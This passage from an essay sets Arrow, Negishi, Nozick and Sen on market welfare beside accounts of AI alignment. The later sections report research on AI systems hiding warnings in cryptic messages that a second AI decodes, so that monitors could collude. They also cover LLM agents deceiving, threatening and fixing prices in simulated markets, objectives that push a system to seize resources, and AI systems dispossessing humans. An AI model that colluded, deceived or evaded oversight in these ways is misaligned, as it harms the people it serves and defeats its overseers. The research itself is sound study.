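Majority voting breaks the second condition, as in the example of the council with its arena, bathhouse and cinema. Awarding points by rank breaks the last condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three voters and four candidates, who earn 4, 3, 2 or 1 points from each voter, from first place to last. Two voters rank the candidates B, A, C, D and the third ranks them A, B, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the third voter moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 points to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about which of A and B is better.

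More information about preferences can help, but only if it can be compared between people. Voters could grade the options instead of ranking them, an approach Arrow came to see as promising late in life. But one voter may call "good" what another calls "acceptable", and if people use very different standards, a similar impossibility result applies. Sen showed in 1970 that even numerical utilities don't avoid the problem unless the planner can compare the strength of different people's preferences.

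Arrow thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng replies that questions of distribution can't be settled without comparing people's utilities, and that common sense supports doing so. A nurse who treats a broken leg before a grazed knee makes such a comparison. It is hard to see how anyone could run a casualty ward or a family while believing these comparisons are meaningless.

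A market produces one outcome, which depends on what people own as well as on what they prefer. It doesn't rank all the possible states of society, so Arrow's theorem is not an objection to markets. Nobody in the market has to compare one person's utility with another's, but an economist can work out which weights on people's utilities would have led a planner to choose the market's outcome.

### The weights hidden in a market

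Negishi (1960) showed in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that, under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of wealth, the extra utility they would get from one more unit of wealth. An extra pound usually adds less utility for a richer person, so the rich tend to get larger weights.

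Suppose an economy has 100 units of rice and 100 of oil. Maya owns 95 of the rice and 85 of the oil, and Leo owns the rest. Each has the utility function ln(rice) + ln(oil), where ln is the natural logarithm, so every doubling of a good adds the same amount of utility. People with this function spend half their wealth on each good. Since there is as much rice as oil, both goods sell at the same price, which we can set at 1. Maya's wealth is then 180 and Leo's is 20. She trades 5 units of rice for 5 of Leo's oil, which leaves her with 90 of each good and him with 10 of each.

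A person with wealth *w* buys *w*/2 of each good and gets a utility of 2 ln(*w*/2), so their marginal utility of wealth is 2/*w*. That is 1/90 for Maya and 1/10 for Leo. The inverses are 90 and 10, or 0.9 and 0.1 if the weights are to add up to one. A planner who used those weights would choose Maya's amount *x* of each good to maximise

0.9 ln *x* + 0.1 ln(100 − *x*).

The maximum is where 0.9/*x* = 0.1/(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 90, the same as in the market. With equal weights, *x* = 50.

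| Allocation | Sum of utilities, unweighted | Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before trade | 13.31 | 8.53 |
| After trade (90 and 10 of each good) | 13.60 | 8.56 |
| Equal division (50 of each good) | 15.65 | 7.82 |

Trade raises both the unweighted total of Maya's and Leo's utility and the total calculated with the market's weights. Moving from the market's outcome to an equal division raises the unweighted total but lowers the weighted one. For example, if Maya gave Leo one unit of each good, he would gain about eight and a half times as much utility as she would lose. But her utility has nine times the weight of his in the weighted total, so the gift would lower that total.

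Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on these weights, points out that with logarithmic utility they are proportional to wealth. More generally, Negishi's weights cancel the effect of wealth on the value of an extra pound, so a gain of £1 counts the same whoever receives it. This is close to Coase's standard, the value of production at market prices. Maximising that value amounts to choosing a particular set of weights, though it can look like a neutral, technical aim.

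These weights also affect policy through some economic models of climate change. Stanton objects that using them freezes the current distribution of income between regions of the world. Without the weights, the models would recommend making regional incomes equal. Stanton describes the advice they give with the weights as best only for a world in which such redistribution can't happen. The Equitable Growth commentary argues that the weights can mislead even in that world. Suppose cutting emissions costs someone with an income of £90,000 £100 and saves someone with £10,000 £50. With Negishi's weights, the cut is a mistake because the £100 loss is larger than the £50 gain. With equal weights and logarithmic utility, the poorer person's gain is about four and a half times the richer person's loss, whether or not anyone can transfer money between them.

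The market responds to what both Leo and Maya want, but the weights show that it responds much more strongly to Maya. If Leo began spending 60% of his wealth on rice instead of half, the price of rice would rise by about 4% relative to oil. If Maya did the same, it would rise by about 44%. Where producers can switch between crops, her change of taste would therefore move far more land into rice than his would.

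Nobody in the market is trying to maximize the weighted sum of utilities. Negishi used the function as a step in proving that an equilibrium exists. The method starts with arbitrary weights and raises the weight of anyone whose wealth exceeds the cost of the bundle those weights give them. With equal weights, Maya would get goods worth 100 while owning goods worth 180, so her weight has to rise. At a weight of 0.9, her bundle costs exactly what she can afford. The weights therefore depend on who owns what, and it would be a mistake to call the weighted sum the market's goal.

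The result also depends on the assumptions of competitive theory. When the publisher refused to sell its second reader a cheap copy, or Ben's trumpet kept the neighbour awake, there were still gains that nobody had captured. A Pareto improvement raises every weighted sum of utilities whose weights are all positive, so an outcome that leaves room for one doesn't maximise any such sum. Negishi's weights don't extend to economies with frictions, for which Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2018) propose different weights.

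The conclusion that the market in the example favours Maya unfairly depends on the assumption that she and Leo get the same utility from the same goods. If Maya got nine times as much utility as Leo from every good, her marginal utility of wealth would equal his, and the market would maximise the unweighted sum of their utilities. Few people believe that the rich enjoy things so much more intensely. But those who reject all comparisons of utility between people can't say whether the market gives Maya too much weight or the right amount.

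### Redistribute first, then trade

Economists' standard reply to complaints about distribution is the second welfare theorem, which says that, under suitable assumptions, any Pareto efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium if people start with the right holdings. A government that wants equal shares can move 80 units of oil from Maya to Leo instead of rationing rice and oil. Each of them then has goods worth 100, and they will trade 45 units of rice for 45 of oil, so that each ends up with 50 units of rice and 50 of oil. The government has to decide how wealthy each person should be, but it can leave the allocation of particular goods to trade.

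This reply is popular with people who otherwise disagree about most things. *The Moral Standing of the Market* (Sen 1985) observes in a note that early work on the efficiency of markets came from socialists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner. They wanted to use prices to coordinate the economy while letting society choose the distribution.

*The Economy's Potential* (2022) notes that the second theorem depends on convexity, which the first theorem, about the efficiency of equilibrium, does not require. Roughly, people must like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one, and firms must not become ever more efficient as they grow. A railway is a typical exception, because an extra passenger costs it almost nothing, and fares that covered only that cost would never pay for the track. Even with convexity, there may be more than one equilibrium after the redistribution,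 and the market may not reach the intended one.

Lack of information is a more serious obstacle. In the example the government can see what Maya owns, but much real wealth consists of abilities that only their owners know about. Suppose the government wants to move 40 from each person who can earn 100 to each person who can earn only 20. A surgeon who finds her work a strain, and would give up 30 to avoid it, would be left with the equivalent of 100 − 40 − 30 = 30 if she admitted her ability. If she took an easy job that pays 20 and claimed she could do no better, she would have 20 + 40 = 60. Sen notes that economists have designed schemes to make people reveal how much they want a shared good such as a park, but that these schemes take the initial distribution as given. They don't get people to reveal what a government would need to know to choose that distribution.

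Governments therefore tax what they can observe, such as income, which leads some people to earn less. The transfers that the theorem requires would also face opposition from the people who would lose by them, who are often better organised than those who would gain. So the theorem shows that efficiency and equality are compatible in principle, but it doesn't justify a market without the redistribution. Using the theorem also means judging the right distribution by a standard outside the market.

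### Is there anything to compare?

The economist James Buchanan thought it was a mistake for economists to compare the market with a planner. In his 1982 note *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, he objected to Barry's remark that spontaneous orders look like the work of an all-knowing designer. The remark implies that a designer who knew everyone's utility function could produce the same result by decree, and that the market is only an easier way to reach it. In Buchanan's view, people have no such functions before they trade. They face real choices, and an economist can fit a function to those choices only afterwards. The order of the market is "defined as the outcome of the process that generates it", so without that process even an all-knowing designer would have no result to reproduce.

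People can form preferences in the course of a market exchange. For example, a woman goes out for a coat, gets talking to a dealer and comes home with a guitar, though a survey that morning would have found no wish for one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and gives this as one objection to using preferences as the objective for an AI system.

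Buchanan's argument is persuasive for guitars but less so for rice, because Leo doesn't need a market to discover that he would rather have enough to eat, and a planner could safely have predicted it. The argument also creates a problem for defenders of markets. If people's wants don't exist before they trade, nobody can say that trade gave them what they wanted, or that the outcome would have been different had they wanted something else, so the tests of match and responsiveness can't be applied. And if the right order is whatever the process produces, the outcome is right by definition, which is no credit to markets.

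The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people could judge a market outcome by its history. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he held that a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings justly and passed them on by gift or voluntary exchange, and that past violations of these rules should be corrected. In his best-known example, a society starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks just. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick asked what could be unjust about the result, since every fan chose to pay. He argued that a government would have to keep interfering with what people do with their own money to maintain any favoured pattern.

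By Nozick's standard, the figures 90 and 10 don't show whether Maya's share is just. Her share may be just if she got rich by singing to willing audiences, but it is unjust if her grandfather seized the rice fields. A social welfare function that depends only on the final utilities can't distinguish the two cases. Nozick's account has the advantage of distinguishing them, but applying it requires a record of how people acquired their property, and most land has changed hands by force at some time.

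Sugden (2019), in *The community of advantage*, judges a market by the opportunities it offers, a standard that requires neither a utility function nor knowledge of the outcome's history. A market does well if each person can get "whatever he wants and is willing to pay for", including when he changes his mind. Psychologists and economists have found that people's choices often depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as which other options are on display. Many economists treat these effects as errors and try to reconstruct what a person would choose without them. Sugden replies that there is no good evidence that people contain such an "inner rational agent".

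*Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) defines a strong criterion for sets of trading opportunities. A set meets the criterion if supply equals demand and every group of people can make any feasible set of trades among themselves that they might all want to make. Every competitive equilibrium meets it, and in the limit, as an economy grows through replication, only competitive equilibria do.

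When rice and oil have equal prices, Maya and Leo can each exchange one for the other at a rate of one to one. Any private deal on other terms gives one of them less than the market would, so that person has no reason to accept it. This argument assumes only that people would rather have more money than less. It holds even if Leo buys oil whenever the shop displays it next to an expensive brand and rice otherwise, which fits no stable ranking of the two.

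Sugden admits that his basic criterion doesn't address distribution. The strong one doesn't identify a preferred distribution either, since both the 90–10 outcome and the 50–50 outcome after redistribution meet it. Being "willing to pay" also includes being able to pay. Sugden addresses his case for the market to each citizen separately, so each must be able to expect some benefit, and he thinks this usually requires some social insurance. He also supports rules against cartels, monopoly and needlessly confusing prices. But he is doubtful about regulation that helps people restrain themselves, so his standard offers less to a smoker who wishes the shop didn't sell cigarettes.

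Buchanan, Nozick and Sugden all value markets for reasons that don't depend on a social welfare function. Their arguments therefore give little support to the claim that market outcomes embody people's values. Buchanan rejects the separate standard that the claim needs, Nozick's argument is about rights, and Sugden's is about what people could have chosen.

### Sen's case against procedure alone

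Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) argues that whether an outcome is justified depends partly on the outcome itself, not only on the procedure that produced it. His main example is famine. A farm labourer earns 10 a week and rice costs 2 a kilo, so he can buy 5 kilos. Then incomes boom in a nearby city and the price rises to 8. He can now buy only 1.25 kilos, and his family starves. Nobody has robbed him or stopped him from looking for better-paid work, and every sale was voluntary. According to Sen, many major modern famines happened when food was relatively plentiful, sometimes at peak supply, because groups such as landless labourers and fishermen could no longer afford it.

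Historians dispute how much food shortages contributed to particular famines, but Sen's argument depends only on the possibility of a famine in which nobody violates the rights Nozick lists. Nozick left open whether those rights may be violated to prevent a catastrophe. If they may, outcomes matter at least when they are terrible, and the remaining dispute is about how bad an outcome must be to justify violating rights.

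Sen thinks other things matter besides outcomes. He thinks one person's deliberate violation of another's freedom is especially bad, even if both people's opportunities end up much the same. He also criticises the usual economic view of choice. If a shop removed every book except the one Ben was going to buy, Ben would lose the freedom to choose, but a utility function based only on what he ends up with would show no loss. Sen wants to count that freedom alongside the abilities by which he judges a society.

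### Which disagreements are about facts

Both a utility-based account and a procedural one support Maya and Leo's original swap of rice for oil. The swap raises any positively weighted sum of their utilities, both people consented to it, and neither Nozick nor Sugden would want to prevent it. Both accounts can also give grounds for condemning a cartel or a fraud, though the grounds differ. The accounts disagree about taking 40 units of each good from Maya and giving them to Leo. With equal weights, this transfer greatly increases the sum of utilities. Nozick would consider it wrong unless Maya's title to the goods is faulty, and Buchanan would deny that there is any scale on which it could be an improvement.

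Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Surveys and experiments can show that people believe Maya's utility ought to count as much as Leo's, or that a just history makes a 90–10 division acceptable, but they cannot establish that these beliefs are correct.

Other parts are factual. Land records and court archives provide evidence of how people acquired their wealth. Experiments can show how stable people's preferences are, and so how much of Buchanan's and Sugden's criticism applies to a given choice. The criticism may well apply more to guitars and phone contracts than to food and medicine. Investigators can find out whether people starved because there was no food or because they couldn't pay for it.

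How much a transfer wastes is also a factual question. If moving goods from Maya to Leo destroyed some of them, a planner with equal weights would have to compare Maya's loss with Leo's gain. In the example, taking 40 units of each good from Maya leaves the unweighted sum unchanged if only 8 reach Leo, because 50 × 18 = 90 × 10. The transfer would therefore lower the sum only if more than four-fifths went to waste. This threshold is much lower when the gap in wealth is smaller. If the two started with 60 and 40 units of each good and the planner took 10 of each from Maya, it would be one-fifth. So two people who both want to maximise the unweighted sum can disagree about redistribution simply because they expect different amounts of waste. Under the market's own weights, neither transfer would be worth making even if nothing went to waste.

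## Aligning AI by a stated objective or by institutions

The planner who divided rice and oil between Maya and Leo could be a machine. On the utility-based account of AI alignment, builders find out what people value, express it as an objective that scores each outcome, and build a system that maximizes the expected score. Supporters of the institutional account want AI systems to take part in markets, courts and customs, under rules that also bind everyone else, rather than maximize a score.

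### Learning an objective from what people do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues break the utility-based account into four claims:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and AI systems should do the same.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy some combination of their preferences.

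Most approaches to alignment rely on at least two of these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, a program infers a score that would explain their choices, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well.

The inference usually assumes that people tend to pick the better option but sometimes slip. In the standard formula, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e*^(*βU*), where *U* is the option's utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks what has more utility. Suppose a smoker buys a packet on nine days out of ten. Then *β* times the difference in utility between buying and not buying must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. If *β* is 1, buying is better for her by 2.2, but if *β* is −1, buying is worse for her by 2.2 and she usually picks the worse option. Both readings fit her purchases, and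 the second is closer to what many smokers say about themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that favouring simpler explanations doesn't reliably rule out such readings. Developers therefore have to make an assumption about when people choose well that they can't get from the choices themselves.

### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed what he saw as a better target for AI than people's actual choices, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be, then act where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. This turns the test of endorsement into a goal, because the system predicts what informed people would approve of and brings it about.

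The proposal handles some cases where a fixed list of values would fail. One example is a list drawn from the opinions of Chinese parents when foot-binding was the custom. An extrapolation would start with the same parents but add what they didn't know, including that their neighbours would stop binding if enough families stopped together. It would probably show that they wanted daughters who could both marry and walk.

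There is no agreed procedure for the extrapolation, though, and the result may depend on details such as the order in which people learn things. Someone who reads a defence of eating meat before visiting a slaughterhouse may end up with a different view from someone who visits first and reads afterwards. People would also struggle to check the answer, because they lack the knowledge and wisdom that the system is supposed to add. The proposal gives little guidance on what to do when people's extrapolated wishes conflict.

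### How a nearly right objective can end badly

Suppose an AI system divides 100 hours of staff time a week in a care home between medical checks and keeping the residents company. The residents need both, so their welfare is the number of hours spent on checks multiplied by the number spent on company. The managers gave the system an objective that counts only the checks.

| Hours of checks | Hours of company | Score on the written objective | Value to the residents |
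|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the home starts with 20 hours of checks, a weak system that can move only 30 hours helps the residents. A stronger system with the same objective that can move all the hours harms them greatly. Managers who had tested only the weak system would have seen no problem. The researcher Katja Grace has described an extreme case in which a system far more capable than people has the sole task of settling a mathematical question. It might build weapons and seize resources to get more computing power, because nobody told it that anything else mattered.

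The harm an error does depends on the form of the objective as well as the size of the error, so some small errors are fatal and others are not. Suppose the managers had included both kinds of hours but given checks slightly too much weight, with the score checks^0.6 × company^0.4. The system would choose 60 hours of checks and 40 of company, which is worth 2,400 to the residents, only 4% below the best. But if the score were 0.51 times the checks plus 0.49 times the company, the system would put all 100 hours into checks and none into company, which is worth nothing to the residents.

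In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building systems that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a system estimates an 80% chance that a new timetable is worth 10 to the residents and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the residents would turn down a bad timetable, so the system has a reason to ask. But if the system is 99% confident that the timetable is good, the benefit of asking falls from 4 to 0.2, and a small delay could outweigh it. A system that is confident and wrong may therefore not ask. The method also needs people who can recognise a bad plan.

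### Hanson's retirement country

In 2009 Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about robots' laws than about the robots' values. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reprints a passage in which he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people's savings could buy a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

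Grace agreed that law would and should get more attention than values. She still thought shared values would be better in principle, because an economy aimed above all at pleasing you would do far more for you than one that merely traded with you. But people can't predict how a more capable system will pursue a given set of values, so they can't easily tell from its behaviour whether it has them. Rules are easier to check. An inspector can measure how much arsenic a paint factory puts in the river, but could hardly check whether its managers had weighed the town's interests correctly. Even if a system's programmers know what values they gave it, everyone else has to take their word for it.

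Grace's argument holds only if no single system quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. Nobody could enforce a law against such a system, so only its values would matter. If AI improves in steps and no single system outgrows society for a long time, rules matter more. So people can disagree about how much laws and values matter simply because they expect AI to develop at different speeds.

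### Many AI systems that check each other

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of *Gaming the Future*, also argues against trying to build a single well-meaning AI ruler. A government that expects a rival to have an AI that can take over the world has a reason to attack first, even if such an AI is impossible. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann think today's voluntary order already serves people, and would rather admit many AI systems into it. If each system is a small player that depends on the others' work, it benefits from upholding the rules.

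They treat a request to an AI as a hiring problem. A person can choose the agent carefully, inspect it, limit what it may do, explain the task, reward cooperation and monitor the results. None of these is reliable alone, but together they can be. If inspection, limits and monitoring each fail to stop one bad agent in five, only one in 125 gets past all three when they fail independently, but one in five still gets through when the same trick defeats them all.

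The chapter describes an experiment that casts doubt on whether AI systems would monitor each other independently. De Witt and colleagues gave an AI unfavourable inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but allowed it to discuss the weather. When someone asked about investing in the company, it replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. People found the remark cryptic, but a second AI worked out the warning. If AI systems can pass messages that people can't understand, a system meant to monitor others may be colluding with them. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann add that emotions people can't easily fake, such as shame, help to make human contracts work, and that it will be difficult to build AI agents with anything similar.

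### Coexistence and role-specific standards

In work from 2025, Joel Leibo and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, question whether there is a single set of human values to align AI with. They treat people's values as products of convention, so more information and reflection need not bring people to agree. They would ask how people with lasting disagreements can live together, and would fit AI into the arrangements that already make this possible. On this view, an AI system should do what is appropriate in its setting. A mildly rude joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support line. They favour many specialised systems and overlapping centres of authority, of the kind Ostrom studied, so that no person, company or AI can escape the others' control.

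A defender of extrapolated volition can reply that it acts only where people's values already agree. Leibo answers that somebody has to judge where they agree. People find it hard to tell which of their own moral rules other cultures share, because local and universal rules feel equally binding. This is a good reason to distrust a small team that is sure it knows what humanity wants. It is a weaker reason to doubt broad claims, such as that people nearly everywhere object to strangers killing them, and a powerful AI would most need to respect those claims.

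Another objection is that some customs are atrocities that nobody should compromise with. Leibo and his co-authors think societies can defend a ban on war crimes as a condition of living together, without calling it a timeless truth. But they accept that an order can also be stable because of force, habit or the self-interest of the powerful. Coexistence is therefore a weaker standard than endorsement, and a slaveholding society could meet that standard of coexistence for generations.

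Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. The standard for a tutor might forbid doing a pupil's homework, even though the pupil would prefer it. This avoids having to combine everyone's preferences into one objective, but bargaining power can still be unequal. If landowners and harvest workers negotiated the standards for a system that assigns farm work, the owners could hold out longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on contractualism, the view that principles are fair if people could justify them to each other. On that view an agreement counts only if its terms are fair, so someone has to decide what fair terms are before the bargaining starts.

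### Institutions that lose sight of what people value

Fitting AI into existing institutions is a poor plan if those institutions serve people badly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI can do exactly what a company wants and still harm people, because the company wants the wrong thing. Suppose a woman joins a social network to feel close to her friends. The software records how much she scrolls, the company counts her as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue. These figures depend on what she does and would be the same if she felt lonely the whole time.

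Votes can lose information in a similar way. A ballot shows that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round, but it leaves out their reasons. The disagreement then looks like a difference in taste, although each side has arguments that the other could answer. Political pressure can also narrow the choices. If policy debates are about raising test scores, parents who want schools to produce creative or well-rounded people may have nobody to vote for. The argument is weaker for votes than for markets. Democracies also have legislators who hold debates and judges who publish their reasons, so some of what voters care about can still influence decisions.

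Edelman and colleagues also doubt that writing values down in ordinary language solves the problem. If a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas instead. They recommend "thick" models of value, which record what people care about in a structured form that separates lasting values from passing wants, addictions and slogans.

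Its main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviewed people about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When the model asked them to reflect, they spoke of giving her the chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values would make someone wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

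That is encouraging evidence of endorsement, though mainly of a procedure for deciding how a chatbot should answer. The method also filters out ideological statements, so if someone sincerely thinks scripture settles the question, the record may instead contain a value about mentors. The interviewer may also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that AI systems can mistake suggestions users merely accepted for the users' own values.

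For markets, the paper suggests intermediaries that would represent thousands of customers and pay companies according to how much the customers' lives improve. Suppose a company earns £5 a month from a user who scrolls compulsively and £2 from one who uses the app briefly and benefits. If an intermediary paid £4 a month for the benefit, the company would earn £6 from the second user, more than from the first. But the company could also collect the £4 by raising the measure of benefit without improving anyone's life, as in the care home example. The paper acknowledges that the measures need to resist manipulation, and describes work on thick models as still mostly theoretical.

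### When AI agents form their own conventions

Researchers have begun to test whether an order made up of AI agents reflects the leanings of its members. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a language model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. In each round, both agents in a pair picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points each if they matched and losing 50 each if they didn't. The agents saw only their own last five rounds, and their instructions didn't mention a group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter.

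Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual agents had no detectable preference. In a version with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. By the third round the figure was 56.3%, because the model reacted unevenly to mixed experience, and repeated play turned this unevenness into a strong collective bias. An agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, went on to choose M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

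Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that models shown the instructions wrongly identified it as a game against a single opponent, and that the favoured letter varies between models. The objection may explain some of the agreement, but it doesn't explain the bias, because recognising the game gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q.

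A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), used pairs of socially loaded words and found that interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a model's leaning. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Outcomes also depended less on chance as groups grew. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size reported and in all runs at the largest. To make large groups practical to study, the researchers simulated them using choice probabilities recorded from each model.

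These experiments show that testing AI systems one at a time can miss what they will do together. They also suggest that a narrow interest could steer a group of AI agents. When Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, these overturned the convention once they made up a large enough share of the group, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter. The experiments don't show groups overriding anything that the agents value, though, because an agent's leaning towards a word is only a statistical habit.

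### Competing for customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when AI systems are trained to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model played 20 people, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the winning versions and, in one method, also on the audience's comments. A separate model checked the messages for problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after the training that included comments.

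| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

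Nine of the ten rates rose despite instructions to stay truthful, and only Llama's social media disinformation fell. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. But most of the increases were small. Misrepresentation, for example, rose by three or four sales pitches in a thousand. The training also made the pitches more appealing to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

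These results are a problem for both accounts of alignment, because the audience's choice, which the training maximised, is both a stated objective and what a market or an election rewards. Leaving out the objective doesn't necessarily help. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) specified no reward and never told the agents how payment worked, yet under one payment rule they drifted towards shorter and less accurate work.

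Agents may deceive without any such training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for work had a deception rate above 84% even when their instructions didn't mention deception. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), Li, Acquisti and colleagues studied 13 advanced models running rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The models were instructed to make a profit, and the instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged honesty. Of 2,583 emails between the businesses, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. In one, an agent suggested that everyone charge $3 for water.

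About two-thirds of these emails were false factual claims, and many may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 218 of the problem emails and could confirm a bad intention in only 33. However, all 137 false claims about payments concerned facts that the agent could have looked up in its bank records, and in 73% of cases it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. Bad conduct also seemed to spread. An agent that had recently received such an email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, enough to raise a 10% chance to about 15%. This is a correlation, and the study doesn't establish that competition caused the behaviour.

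*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that most researchers either diagnose such dishonesty or try to change the model, and suggests changing the incentives that a marketplace controls. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, with GPT-4o agents as buyers and sellers. An honest seller of a good product made $4, while one who passed off a poor product as good made $6. In one version of the market, buyers' ratings were the only protection. In the other, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, which went to the buyer, less a small fee, if the claim proved false. The deposit for a product advertised as good was $8. With that deposit at stake, cheating pays less on average than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims, since at exactly a quarter a cheating seller averages 6 − 8 ×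 0.25 = 4 dollars, the same as an honest one.

Deposits cut counterfeits from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both buyers and honest trade did better. But each market had only five runs, and the benefit depended on conditions. When Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and told them of a price war, counterfeit sales averaged 9.8 per run with ratings alone and 8.0 with deposits. The original market had averaged 45.8 with ratings alone, so the change in conditions reduced counterfeits more than deposits had. The experiment still supports the institutional account on one point, since a rule changed the agents' behavior without retraining. It gives less support to undesigned order, because the researchers designed the rule.

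### Whom an order of many agents protects

Hanson's retirees are safe only if the robots apply their law to people. Suppose AI systems own 80 units of wealth and people own 20. The AI systems could act together to take it all, but breaking the law might lead them to start robbing each other, which would destroy half of all the wealth. If the chance of this is *q*, they would end up with 100 − 50*q* on average, so they gain if *q* is below 40%. If people own only 2 units, the AI systems gain only if *q* is below 4%. For a given risk, people with a small share are therefore safer than people with a large one, which fits Hanson's hope for a comfortable but not central place.

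However, the AI systems may be able to lower *q*. If they can write a legal exception that plainly covers only people, robbing people sets no precedent that threatens an AI, and even 2 units are worth taking. Human law has contained such exceptions. California's bar on Chinese witnesses, for example, left white residents able to keep relying on the courts. People would therefore need some way to deter the AI systems from writing an exception, such as control over the hardware or allies among the AI systems. But people might lose that power once AI did most of the work.

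A stated objective has the advantage that it can give full weight to someone who has no power, such as an infant. But whoever writes the objective may leave that person out, and if the system is strong enough, nobody can correct the omission afterwards. If many agents check each other, people at least have a chance to notice a mistake and object.

Each approach can also make up for weaknesses in the other. AI systems that valued keeping people under the law's protection would have a reason not to write the exception, even when writing it would do the systems no harm. This objective is much shorter than a full statement of human values, and outsiders could partly check whether the systems hold it by watching how they treat people who can't retaliate. The objective would still need a sound definition of that protection, because a system could respect everyone's title to their land and still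 poison the river that runs through it if no rule forbade that.

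## Whether the link survives when human work is no longer needed

Hanson's retirees have to rely on others to respect their savings, because nobody needs their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could put almost everyone in that position, even if no AI system breaks a law or plans to take power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls an economy, a state or a culture aligned to the degree that it satisfies people's preferences, whether or not it is just. It argues that all three are fairly well aligned at present because people steer them both explicitly and implicitly. People steer them explicitly by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. They steer them implicitly because companies need staff, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and customs need people to practise them. This implicit link is easy to overlook, since no society has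 ever lacked it. If machines did the work, it would disappear. The explicit link would weaken too, because people without wages would have less to spend, and a strike by people whom nobody employs would disrupt nothing.

### Wages, spending and land

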